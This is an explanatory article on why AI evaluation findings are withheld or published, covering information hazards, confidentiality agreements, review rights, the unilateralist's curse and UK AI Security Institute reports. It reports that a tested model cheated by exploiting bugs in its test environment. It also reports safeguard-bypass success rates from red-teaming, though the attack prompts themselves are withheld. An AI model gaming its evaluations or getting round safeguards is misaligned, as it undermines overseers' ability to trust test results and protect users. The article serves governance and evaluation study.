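# Publication Review, Confidentiality and Information Hazards in Technical AI Governance

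## Why are some findings about AI systems not published?

Technical AI governance is technical work, such as testing AI models, meant to inform decisions about governing AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) lists three uses for it: finding the areas where someone needs to intervene, assessing whether a proposed measure would work, and designing mechanisms that enforce rules or give companies a reason to follow them. People at government institutes, contract research organisations, nonprofits and universities write up much of this work as test reports, critiques of a company's methods or briefings for officials, but they often don't publish everything they know.

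Developers use test reports to repair a model's safeguards, the measures that stop the model from helping with harmful requests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this use, as well as coordination with security experts at bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Policymakers read test reports when they write rules, and businesses read them when they choose a model. A briefing can go to just one of these groups. Publishing findings is difficult mostly because a public report reaches all of them at once, along with people who want to misuse the model and the engineers who will train the next one.

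The most troublesome findings come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Many leading developers have committed to running them regularly, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests in chemistry and biology. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, described several methods it uses. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow measure of what a model can do. In red-teaming, experts interact with the model and try to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model and with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations let the model plan and act on a computer with little human input.

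A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of this sort run before the developer releases the model to the public. A warning at that stage can still change the release, but the tester also has information about a product that the company may not have announced. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* allows only a few days for a light round of automated tests and several weeks for a full round with human experts. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. It can only report what it found, so much of a test's effect depends on whom the institute may tell.

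### The parts of a finding

Evaluators can usually publish some parts of a finding and withhold others. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests a developer's unreleased model in a simulated computer network, and the model completes an intrusion in 4 of 10 runs.

| Part | In the invented example | What a reader cannot judge without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | The model can complete this kind of intrusion, though not reliably | What the evaluator thinks the number means |
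| Score | 4 of 10 runs | How this model compares with others |
| Model's name | The developer and the exact version | Which product the warning concerns |
| Method | The type of simulation, the limits on time and attempts, the rule for success | Whether 4 of 10 is a lot |
| Test items | The simulated network and its answer key | Whether the task was hard or realistic |
| Elicitation technique | The instructions, tools and settings that brought out the model's best performance | Whether an ordinary user could get the same result |
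| Transcripts | The log of what the model wrote and did in each run | Whether the model cheated or the scoring went wrong |

Elicitation means unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at the level that matters for the test, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators rewrite prompts, give the model software tools, train it further or get round its safeguards. They may underestimate the model if they skip this work, but doing it produces a set of instructions that somebody else could follow.

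Evaluators sometimes publish part of a finding and withhold the rest. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), readers could not learn which products these were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, named OpenAI's GPT-5 in its report and gave its conclusions, but cut some supporting detail. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the report, listed the cuts as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, but outsiders cannot check that claim.

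In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the parts of a biological safety evaluation by who should see them. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and an example question with anything hazardous removed, such as the name of a virus. Full threat models (who might attack, and how) and in-depth methods go to trusted experts. Specific vulnerabilities go only to those who must act on them, chiefly the developer. Many of the experts consulted wanted elicitation to be public, but the Forum found too little agreement and suggested that evaluators might publish the hours they spent on it and leave out the technique.

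A score can be hard to interpret if the details of how it was produced are withheld. For example, a score of 40% based on 4 successes in 10 runs has a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) of about 17% to 69%, so publishing the percentage without the number of runs misleads readers. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on the scoring method. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three robust, and any one of them published on its own would have been accurate but nearly useless.

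### Five grounds for withholding

Some findings are not published because they could endanger the public. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as detailed instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum also describes "attention hazards", where a report that contains no instructions may still show an attacker where to look. The evaluator usually decides whether to withhold a finding, often after consulting the developer or outside experts. Withholding is voluntary unless a secrecy law applies. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, withholds material if it falls within an existing set of topics for models to refuse, or if advisers from universities, civil society and governments consider it hazardous.

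The right tier in the Forum's system can depend on the result. The Forum advises evaluators to name the model normally, but not if the test has exposed a weakness in it that could significantly raise biological risk. Once a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level. If evaluators follow this advice, the public will get the most detail about the least dangerous models. In the invented example, a score of 0 out of 10 would be much easier to publish in full.

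**National security.** A government can stop findings from being published on national-security grounds, in some cases by classifying them, which restricts their release by law. A researcher who holds classified information cannot legally release it, even if they think it is harmless. The AI Safety Institute says government evaluators have the advantage of access to security information, and that detailed models of risk often require highly sensitive knowledge about threat actors. But the results of a test that relies on secret information may reveal some of it. Even the developer may not be an appropriate recipient, and the institute wrote that it was still working out how to tell companies about findings that might bear on national security.

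Government institutes withhold some information that is not classified. In its 2024 statement, the AI Safety Institute used a single phrase to describe what it withholds: "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". A reader who finds a gap in one of its reports cannot tell from this phrase whether the gap is due to a statute, a contract or someone's judgement.

Some findings are not published because they are commercially confidential. The developer decides what can be released, and outside testers commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to pass on confidential information. Terms differ between companies. The contract extracts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classify the outputs of an unreleased model, and any work a tester produces by using it, as OpenAI's confidential information.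 Under that wording, even a bare result such as "4 of 10" would be confidential while the model remained unreleased.

The duty also extends beyond the written report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers who work on a test know which developer's model it concerns, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns its staff that they can leak information by confirming that they do *not* have access to a model, since a later refusal to answer would then imply that they do. It also asks them to avoid remarks such as "no lab is close to being able to do this" outside official communications. As a result, the people who know most about unreleased models are limited in what they can say publicly about the field's progress.

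Evaluators choose to withhold some test items to keep their tests valid. A model that has trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem called contamination. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to hold back part of every test set. How much they should hold back is disputed, but it probably has to be a large share, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

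Evaluators sometimes withhold details of a test from the developer whose secrets they protect under an NDA. SecureBio gives companies only summary statistics so that they cannot train for particular tasks. The UK institute similarly keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. As a result, few outsiders can check whether the questions were any good. The Canadian advice for tests with dangerous content would also reduce this problem. It recommends describing how the team built and validated the dataset, and perhaps publishing some synthetic examples.

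**Institutional or political interest.** An organisation's leadership, or the officials above it, may prefer to keep a result private, usually without a statute or contract requiring it. The researchers seldom make this choice themselves. McCaslin and colleagues cite an older example from the pharmaceutical industry, in which Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

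Political reasons for withholding findings are harder to document, because those who act on them rarely put them in writing. A participant in a US government red-teaming exercise wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report on the vulnerabilities it found never appeared, and pointed to the timing, January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* quotes an anonymous participant who suspected political resistance to the report's subject matter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency concerned, declined to comment. First-hand testimony supports the claim that the report was not published, but the political motive is only suspected. A former NIST employee also said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under the previous president,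 which suggests that the change of government is not the whole explanation.

Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out an executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes two questions meant to make such restraints public. One covers legal, procedural or strategic limits on publication, and the other covers the "file drawer", the results that nobody reports.

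### Confidentiality review, approval and peer review

Before a draft is released, someone other than the authors often checks it for content that must not appear. This is called pre-publication review, and its most important feature is how much power the reviewer has. In the invented example, a developer that reviews the draft only for confidential content might ask the evaluator to leave out the model's name until launch day. A developer with a right of approval, the legal power to stop a publication, could block the statement that the model completed the intrusion. In scientific peer review, by contrast, independent experts judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. One of them would surely ask why the evaluator stopped at ten runs.

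A company may have the right to block an evaluator's conclusions but use its review only to check for confidential material. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA that required OpenAI's review and approval. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI was that the company would check for confidential material and not interfere with judgements about risk, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But it also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This seems right, because the contract would have let OpenAI block such conclusions if it disliked them, however it behaved this time. SecureBio's published rules are firmer. Developers see its reports in advance and may point out confidential business information, but they have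 no authority to remove unfavourable results.

METR (2025) describes two reviews, one by METR of OpenAI's testing methods and one by OpenAI of METR's write-up. OpenAI was about to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and it had asked METR to examine how it tested whether a malicious actor could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. This was close to peer review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR's NDA then required it to submit its write-up to OpenAI for approval. In the write-up, METR complained that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High", and in discussing OpenAI's response it mentioned differences between an early draft of the company's paper and the published version. METR reports that OpenAI asked it to remove this comparison because the company treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential.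 METR removed the comparison but kept the complaint.

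## When is a result too dangerous to publish?

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines information hazards to include risks from true information that might get out, as well as from information already released. An evaluator's file of detailed answers to questions about pathogens is therefore a hazard from the day somebody writes it, even if nobody intends to publish it, because it could leak.

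Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and showing that something is possible can be enough. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because pointing out the most potent ones saves an attacker a long search. The invented test in the previous section, in which a model broke into a simulated network in 4 of 10 runs, could produce all three. The log of the model's commands is a data hazard, the news that a model can carry out such an intrusion is an idea hazard, and the model's name is an attention hazard, because attackers then know which product to try.

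He also sorts hazards by effect. In an enemy hazard, an adversary learns something and becomes more dangerous. In an intellectual property hazard, a firm becomes less competitive because a rival learns its secrets. Both fit the definition of an information hazard, so a developer could truthfully apply the term to a passage that threatens only its own market position. A reviewer who uses the term should say who would be harmed and how.

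Bostrom catalogued these hazards but explicitly did not try to determine how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

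Most findings that can help people cause harm can also help others prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed comparing how much a publication helps each group.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people it helps most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The boundaries of this zone depend on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps capable groups that nearly had it already. Working code helps people with much less skill, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

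How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it, whether a good fix exists and how hard the fix would be to distribute. These criteria favor publishing software flaws, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Together, these points make a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

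The case for publishing is weaker when a flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem more than a software flaw, because it exploits social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive on the telephone with synthetic speech. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Detection software may not solve the problem either. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes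 misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

This conclusion does not fully apply to test reports. Suppose an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter for every user at once, much as a website can fix its code. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. The same finding might be publishable after a few weeks in the first case but not in the second. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, though they mention that it helps hold AI labs accountable. Accountability is one of the main reasons to publish an evaluation, so a reviewer who used only their framework would withhold too much.

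They reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish a result because another group soon will. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule when every group justifies publishing by pointing to the others. It is less convincing when a rival's paper is about to be published, because withholding the result would then keep nothing from attackers and give defenders less warning.

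### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can apply this framework to a draft as a series of questions, and should first ask whether the information is already available. Information counts as available only if the likely attackers could find it in a form they could use. In the invented test, the software weakness may be in a public database while the instructions that got the model to exploit it are not. Facts scattered over twenty papers are also less available than the same facts on one page.

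The danger also depends on how specific the draft is. A publication can range from containing everything needed to do the harm to being unusable without a lot of money and further knowledge. The same level of detail might be harmless in a chemistry report but reckless in one about cyberattacks, because a person with little skill can run some exploit code as it stands, whereas someone with the design of a molecule still has to make it.

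The reviewer then has to identify which readers would benefit from the passage and what each would do with it. In the invented test, the developer needs the full log to repair its safeguards, network defenders need to know the kind of weakness, and an official needs the conclusion. If only the developer and two software vendors could act on a detail, sending it to those three provides most of the defensive benefit.

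Publication cannot be undone, so whether the harm can be repaired depends on whether the weakness can be fixed. If a patch is coming, the reviewer can withhold the details until users have installed it. If nobody knows of a fix, the delay has no natural end, and the reviewer should at least set a date to review the decision.

Finally, reviewers can test whether a summary would serve as well as the full passage by asking what the intended reader could no longer decide with only the summary. An official who reads "4 of 10 runs, with a two-hour limit and no human help" loses little by not seeing the commands, but another evaluator might need them to tell whether the model cheated.

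None of these questions has an agreed threshold, so two careful reviewers could answer every question the same way and still disagree about whether to publish. In a discussion recorded by the US National Academies, James Diggans, a biosecurity specialist at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called for a shared vocabulary and "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard.

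### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement is a bigger problem when several groups have the same finding and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such groups will release too much, even if each cares only about the common good.

Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The result changes quickly with the number of groups and their error rate:

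| Chance that a single group errs | 3 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a release has a true value V, which is negative if it does net harm. Each group estimates V with some random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a single group publishes about 16% of the time, and with four groups the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. At a V of about −1.6, a single group publishes 5% of the time. At a V of −3, a single group almost never publishes, and even with ten groups the chance of a release is only a little over 1%. So in this model the unilateralist's curse mostly affects moderately harmful releases, about which sensible people could disagree.

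The 40% figure also depends on the groups erring independently, but groups that test AI models read the same papers and often consult the same few biosecurity experts. If all ten followed one expert who is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a release would be 5%, though all ten would release together. Real cases probably fall between these two figures. There may also be fewer than ten groups, since only two or three outside testers might have access to an unreleased model. And some groups are less careful than others, so one careless group can account for most of the risk.

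Groups can also correct for the curse once they know about it. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to informal discussions that treat the curse as applying to agents in general. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage it without communicating. Each group should assume that it is the only one willing to publish, and ask what the release would be worth in that case. In one version of their model, the best policy for two groups is to publish only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and for four groups the threshold is 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real paper, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler norms, such as holding a vote or deferring to an existing institution. They cite scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for content open to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons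 developers.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a release. If a harmless report needs ten signatures, and each signatory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 40%. An organisation that responds to the curse by adding reviewers, each with a veto, is likely to publish fewer dangerous results but block more harmless ones. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, as long as the voters do not all share the same mistake.

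Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most of his peers with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A norm of deference would have kept him silent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes their concession that it's unclear whether such a norm would have helped in the past. Bostrom and colleagues answer that other pressures may have held people back too much, in which case the curse brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. This seems relevant to AI testing, where evaluators with NDAs already face strong pressure to say nothing, so a further duty to defer could easily make things worse. The case for deference is much stronger for independent groups that test the same public model without NDAs.

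### H5N1, GPT-2 and the toxic molecules

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to have a way to get those details. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

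The compromise collapsed within months. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventual publication in full, partly because nobody had a workable system for deciding who would receive the details and who would safeguard them. In March the board read revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The defensive argument for publishing was that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild birds. The practical lesson is that restricted sharing needs an institution to run it, which did not exist in 2012.

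OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released a paper and a small version but kept back the weights of the larger versions because, as Shevlane and Dafoe recount, it worried that people would mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then, two master's students at Brown University had replicated the model and published their version to show that partial publication was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness.

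The students showed that the delay could not stop a capable team with money for computing. But a delay can still be effective against people who lack the skill or the money, and finished weights would help those people most. It is unclear from the episode how many of them there were.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published a warning about drug-discovery software. Two of the four worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the company behind the research. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, the team reversed the software's scoring so that it rewarded predicted toxicity. In under six hours the software proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted to be more toxic. The team published the running time, the number of molecules and the general approach, but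 withheld operational detail. It never made any of the molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* traces the work from a Swiss conference on security threats to a peer-reviewed commentary, and then to a briefing at the White House science office.

In Bostrom's terms, the team withheld the data and released the idea. They did this on purpose, since a warning has to include the idea to be useful, and King's College London (2022), where one of the co-authors worked, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. Critics thought the danger was overstated. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay noted that the world already has plenty of chemical agents. Kosal, an expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, said that making and handling a novel compound takes sophisticated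 expertise and is harder than for a known one. If the critics are right, publishing was fairly safe, but the finding was also less alarming than the headlines suggested. A reviewer should use the same estimate of the danger to judge how alarming a result is and whether it is safe to publish. It would be inconsistent to call a result alarming in the abstract and then say that the details are harmless because nobody could use them.

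### Controlled access and written rules

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied whether AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could evade this screening. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, reports that in 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin, and nearly all of the sequences passed screening at four companies. It says that when they took a paper about this to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

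The version that *Science* published two years later describes the weakness and the repairs to the screening software. The team arranged tiered access to its data and code instead of putting them online, so different readers get different amounts of detail. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds the material, sorts it by hazard and considers requests from researchers. The H5N1 board had wanted roughly this arrangement in 2011.

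An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought that the repairs did not solve the general problem, and that the need to keep the software secret further showed how weak this kind of defence is. The criticism has some merit, because a screen that fails once people know how it works will probably fail eventually. But a weak defence can be worth protecting while someone builds a better one, and other makers of screening software can ask for the withheld material and check the claims.

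Guidance from 2026 extends the same approach to AI tools and training data. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on interviews with more than 20 experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It recommends setting the level of access according to the tool's risk, and offers criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and practices for checking. NTI also wants access to be equitable, which is difficult if users are vetted by the easiest check, whether they work at a well-known institution. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes that governments and funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassess the restrictions. Evaluators who withhold test questions must also decide whom to trust with them.

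Organisations also write rules for their own staff. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), published by the London AI company Conjecture, covers only findings that could speed progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It expressly excludes risks to the company's reputation. Under the policy, even the fact that Conjecture uses a published technique to train models faster is a hazard, because disclosing it would draw attention to the technique.

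Staff classify each project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to specified groups. An "infohazard coordinator", at first the chief executive, has access to everything. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Making a private project public requires approval from all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Staff who leak on purpose lose their jobs. Staff who are asked directly about a secret should admit that they are keeping one and explain why.

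The rule names the person responsible and excludes embarrassment, the most tempting bad reason for secrecy. But it makes secrecy much easier to start than to end. If each of five project members has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, a harmless result has a 23% chance of being kept private before any outsider has seen it. Conjecture reviews the policy and the access lists every quarter, but it sets no date by which a team must reconsider whether a project still needs to be secret.

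### Can a hazard claim hide weak evidence?

An evaluator or developer who withholds a result as too dangerous to publish may be right, or may have run a poor test, and readers can't tell which. The incentive to use danger as an excuse is strongest in chemistry and biology, where people are reluctant to ask for details. McCaslin and colleagues complain that reports on AI models often omit basic facts about how the developer ran its tests.

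The scores and design of a test can usually be public even if the questions can't. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, shows how much developers can disclose. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each that it meets in full and half a point for each that it meets in part. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of questions, who or what graded the answers, how far the graders agreed, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the performance of human comparison groups. None of this would help anyone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and changed or dropped the criteria that experts flagged as sensitive, so danger is a poor reason for a developer to omit the number of questions.

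In one of STREAM's example answers, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that a model cannot give expert laboratory advice. A higher score would be weak evidence that it can, and would call for more tests. Readers can hold the developer to this interpretation without seeing any of the questions. STREAM also requires a sample question and answer for each test. The sample can omit the pathogen and the laboratory steps, provided that readers can still see how complex the task is. To earn full marks, the developer must also state whether the sample is typical.

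When a necessary detail is too dangerous to print, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report without losing marks under STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, so this would not require a new channel. Readers would have to trust the institute, however. STREAM also measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can get full marks if the report describes it honestly.

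Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the experiment. After the *Science* paper, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues moved from computer predictions to laboratory tests, using safe stand-ins for the dangerous proteins (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). Researchers can publish far more about a harmless protein than about a toxin, but they have to persuade readers that the toxin would behave the same way.

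## What does the UK AI Security Institute publish and withhold?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, set the publication rule mentioned above in February 2024. The institute kept its methods confidential and aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to the three limits on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The rule gives no criteria for choosing that portion, so the best guide is what the institute has released since.

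The institute's February 2024 statement gave less detail about more dangerous subjects. The institute described a bias test in enough detail for a reader to roughly repeat it. For a teenager who liked French and history, a model recommended a career as a diplomat in 93% of cases if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent. On cyberattacks, the institute reported only that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, without naming the models or listing the tasks.

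UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) says the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. This goes further than the 2024 rule because it covers objectives as well as methods. Most of the secrecy concerns one of the agenda's six risk areas, "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that people could use for good or harm. The institute declined to give details of its work in that area but described its aims and methods for the other five. It also published a sample question from its criminal-misuse tests, which asks how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing.

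The institute is also more open about its methods than the 2024 rule suggests. It has released Inspect, the software that runs its tests, for anyone to use. It also published AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, with the company Gray Swan AI, but kept some tasks back for its own tests. The institute's reports describe many of their metrics and protocols, and it mainly withholds private test questions and attack prompts. Guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators document metrics, datasets and protocols transparently, and the UK institute's practice is closer to this than its rule sounds.

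### The anonymous results of May 2024

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* gave the first detailed results, for five models already in public use. The institute identified the models only by colour, and withheld the questions and the attack prompts it had used against their safeguards.

The Institute published a good deal about how the tests worked. It reported that it had asked the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and had compared their answers with those of human experts who had web search and up to an hour per question. It also reported how well its automatic grader agreed with human graders. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.52 between the grader and humans, and 0.8 among the humans. Readers could therefore tell that the grading was imperfect without seeing the questions.

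The missing model names mattered more, because a business choosing a chatbot would want to know which one was the Green model. It complied with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions when testers made no attempt to get round its safeguards. An attacker would have learned little from the names, since every model whose safeguards the institute tested was highly vulnerable to basic attacks, so it is hard to justify the anonymity on safety grounds. Commercial sensitivity, or a wish to keep the companies cooperating, seems a more likely reason. Each developer received the detailed findings for its own model.

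### The joint reports with the US institute

By November 2024 the institute was naming the models it tested. It worked with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives the exact model version, describes how the agents worked, and covers biology, cyber, software development and safeguards.

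The UK institute tested a model on 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them written privately by outside and in-house experts. It kept the private challenges secret but described a few in one line each and explained where the model got stuck. In "My Place", for example, the model found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints.

For safeguards, the institutes published the attacks' success rates but withheld the attacks themselves, identifying them only by labels. "Known Attack #1" got the model to comply with 77.8% of requests from a public set of harmful questions on the first attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. The UK institute had developed this prompt against the previous version of Claude, using a publicly known strategy, and it worked on the new version without changes. Anthropic's customers can see from these rates how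 weak the safeguards were. Although the prompt was withheld, a skilled attacker could probably have found a similar one.

The UK institute published none of its biology findings. It wrote that it was not publishing them "at this time" and gave no reason in that sentence. The US institute published biology results, but it had used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research and had deliberately not tested knowledge of biological weapons. The UK tests probably came closer to weapons, given the institute's work with national-security experts, and that would have made them much harder to release.

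The full report also gave more detail than its summary. The web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, states that the model solved 36% of the "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, compared with 29% for the best of the other models. The technical report adds that there were only 14 such tasks, which means the model solved five and the best of the others solved four. The summary warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, but a reader needs the number of tasks to see that this difference is a single task.

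In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. It again includes biology results from the US institute but not the UK one. It has no section on safeguards, perhaps because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

In both cases the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release and published their report afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, and the institutes published on 19 November. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December, mentioned the two institutes' testing but not their findings, which appeared on 18 December. Until then, early users had to decide without those findings whether to rely on the model.

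The UK institute never published separate reports on some of its tests. According to Anthropic's model card, quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), the UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute. The UK institute's list of posts has no entry for that test. Some figures for the June model became public five months later, when the institutes used it for comparison in the November report. By October 2024 the UK institute had run "several" pre-deployment tests, according to the AI Safety Institute, but it had not yet published a report devoted to any of them.

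### From general trends to named models

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of trends across its two years of testing. According to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied across companies. These findings can help a minister decide whether to worry about safeguards, but a company choosing between two suppliers learns only that the choice matters, not which supplier to choose.

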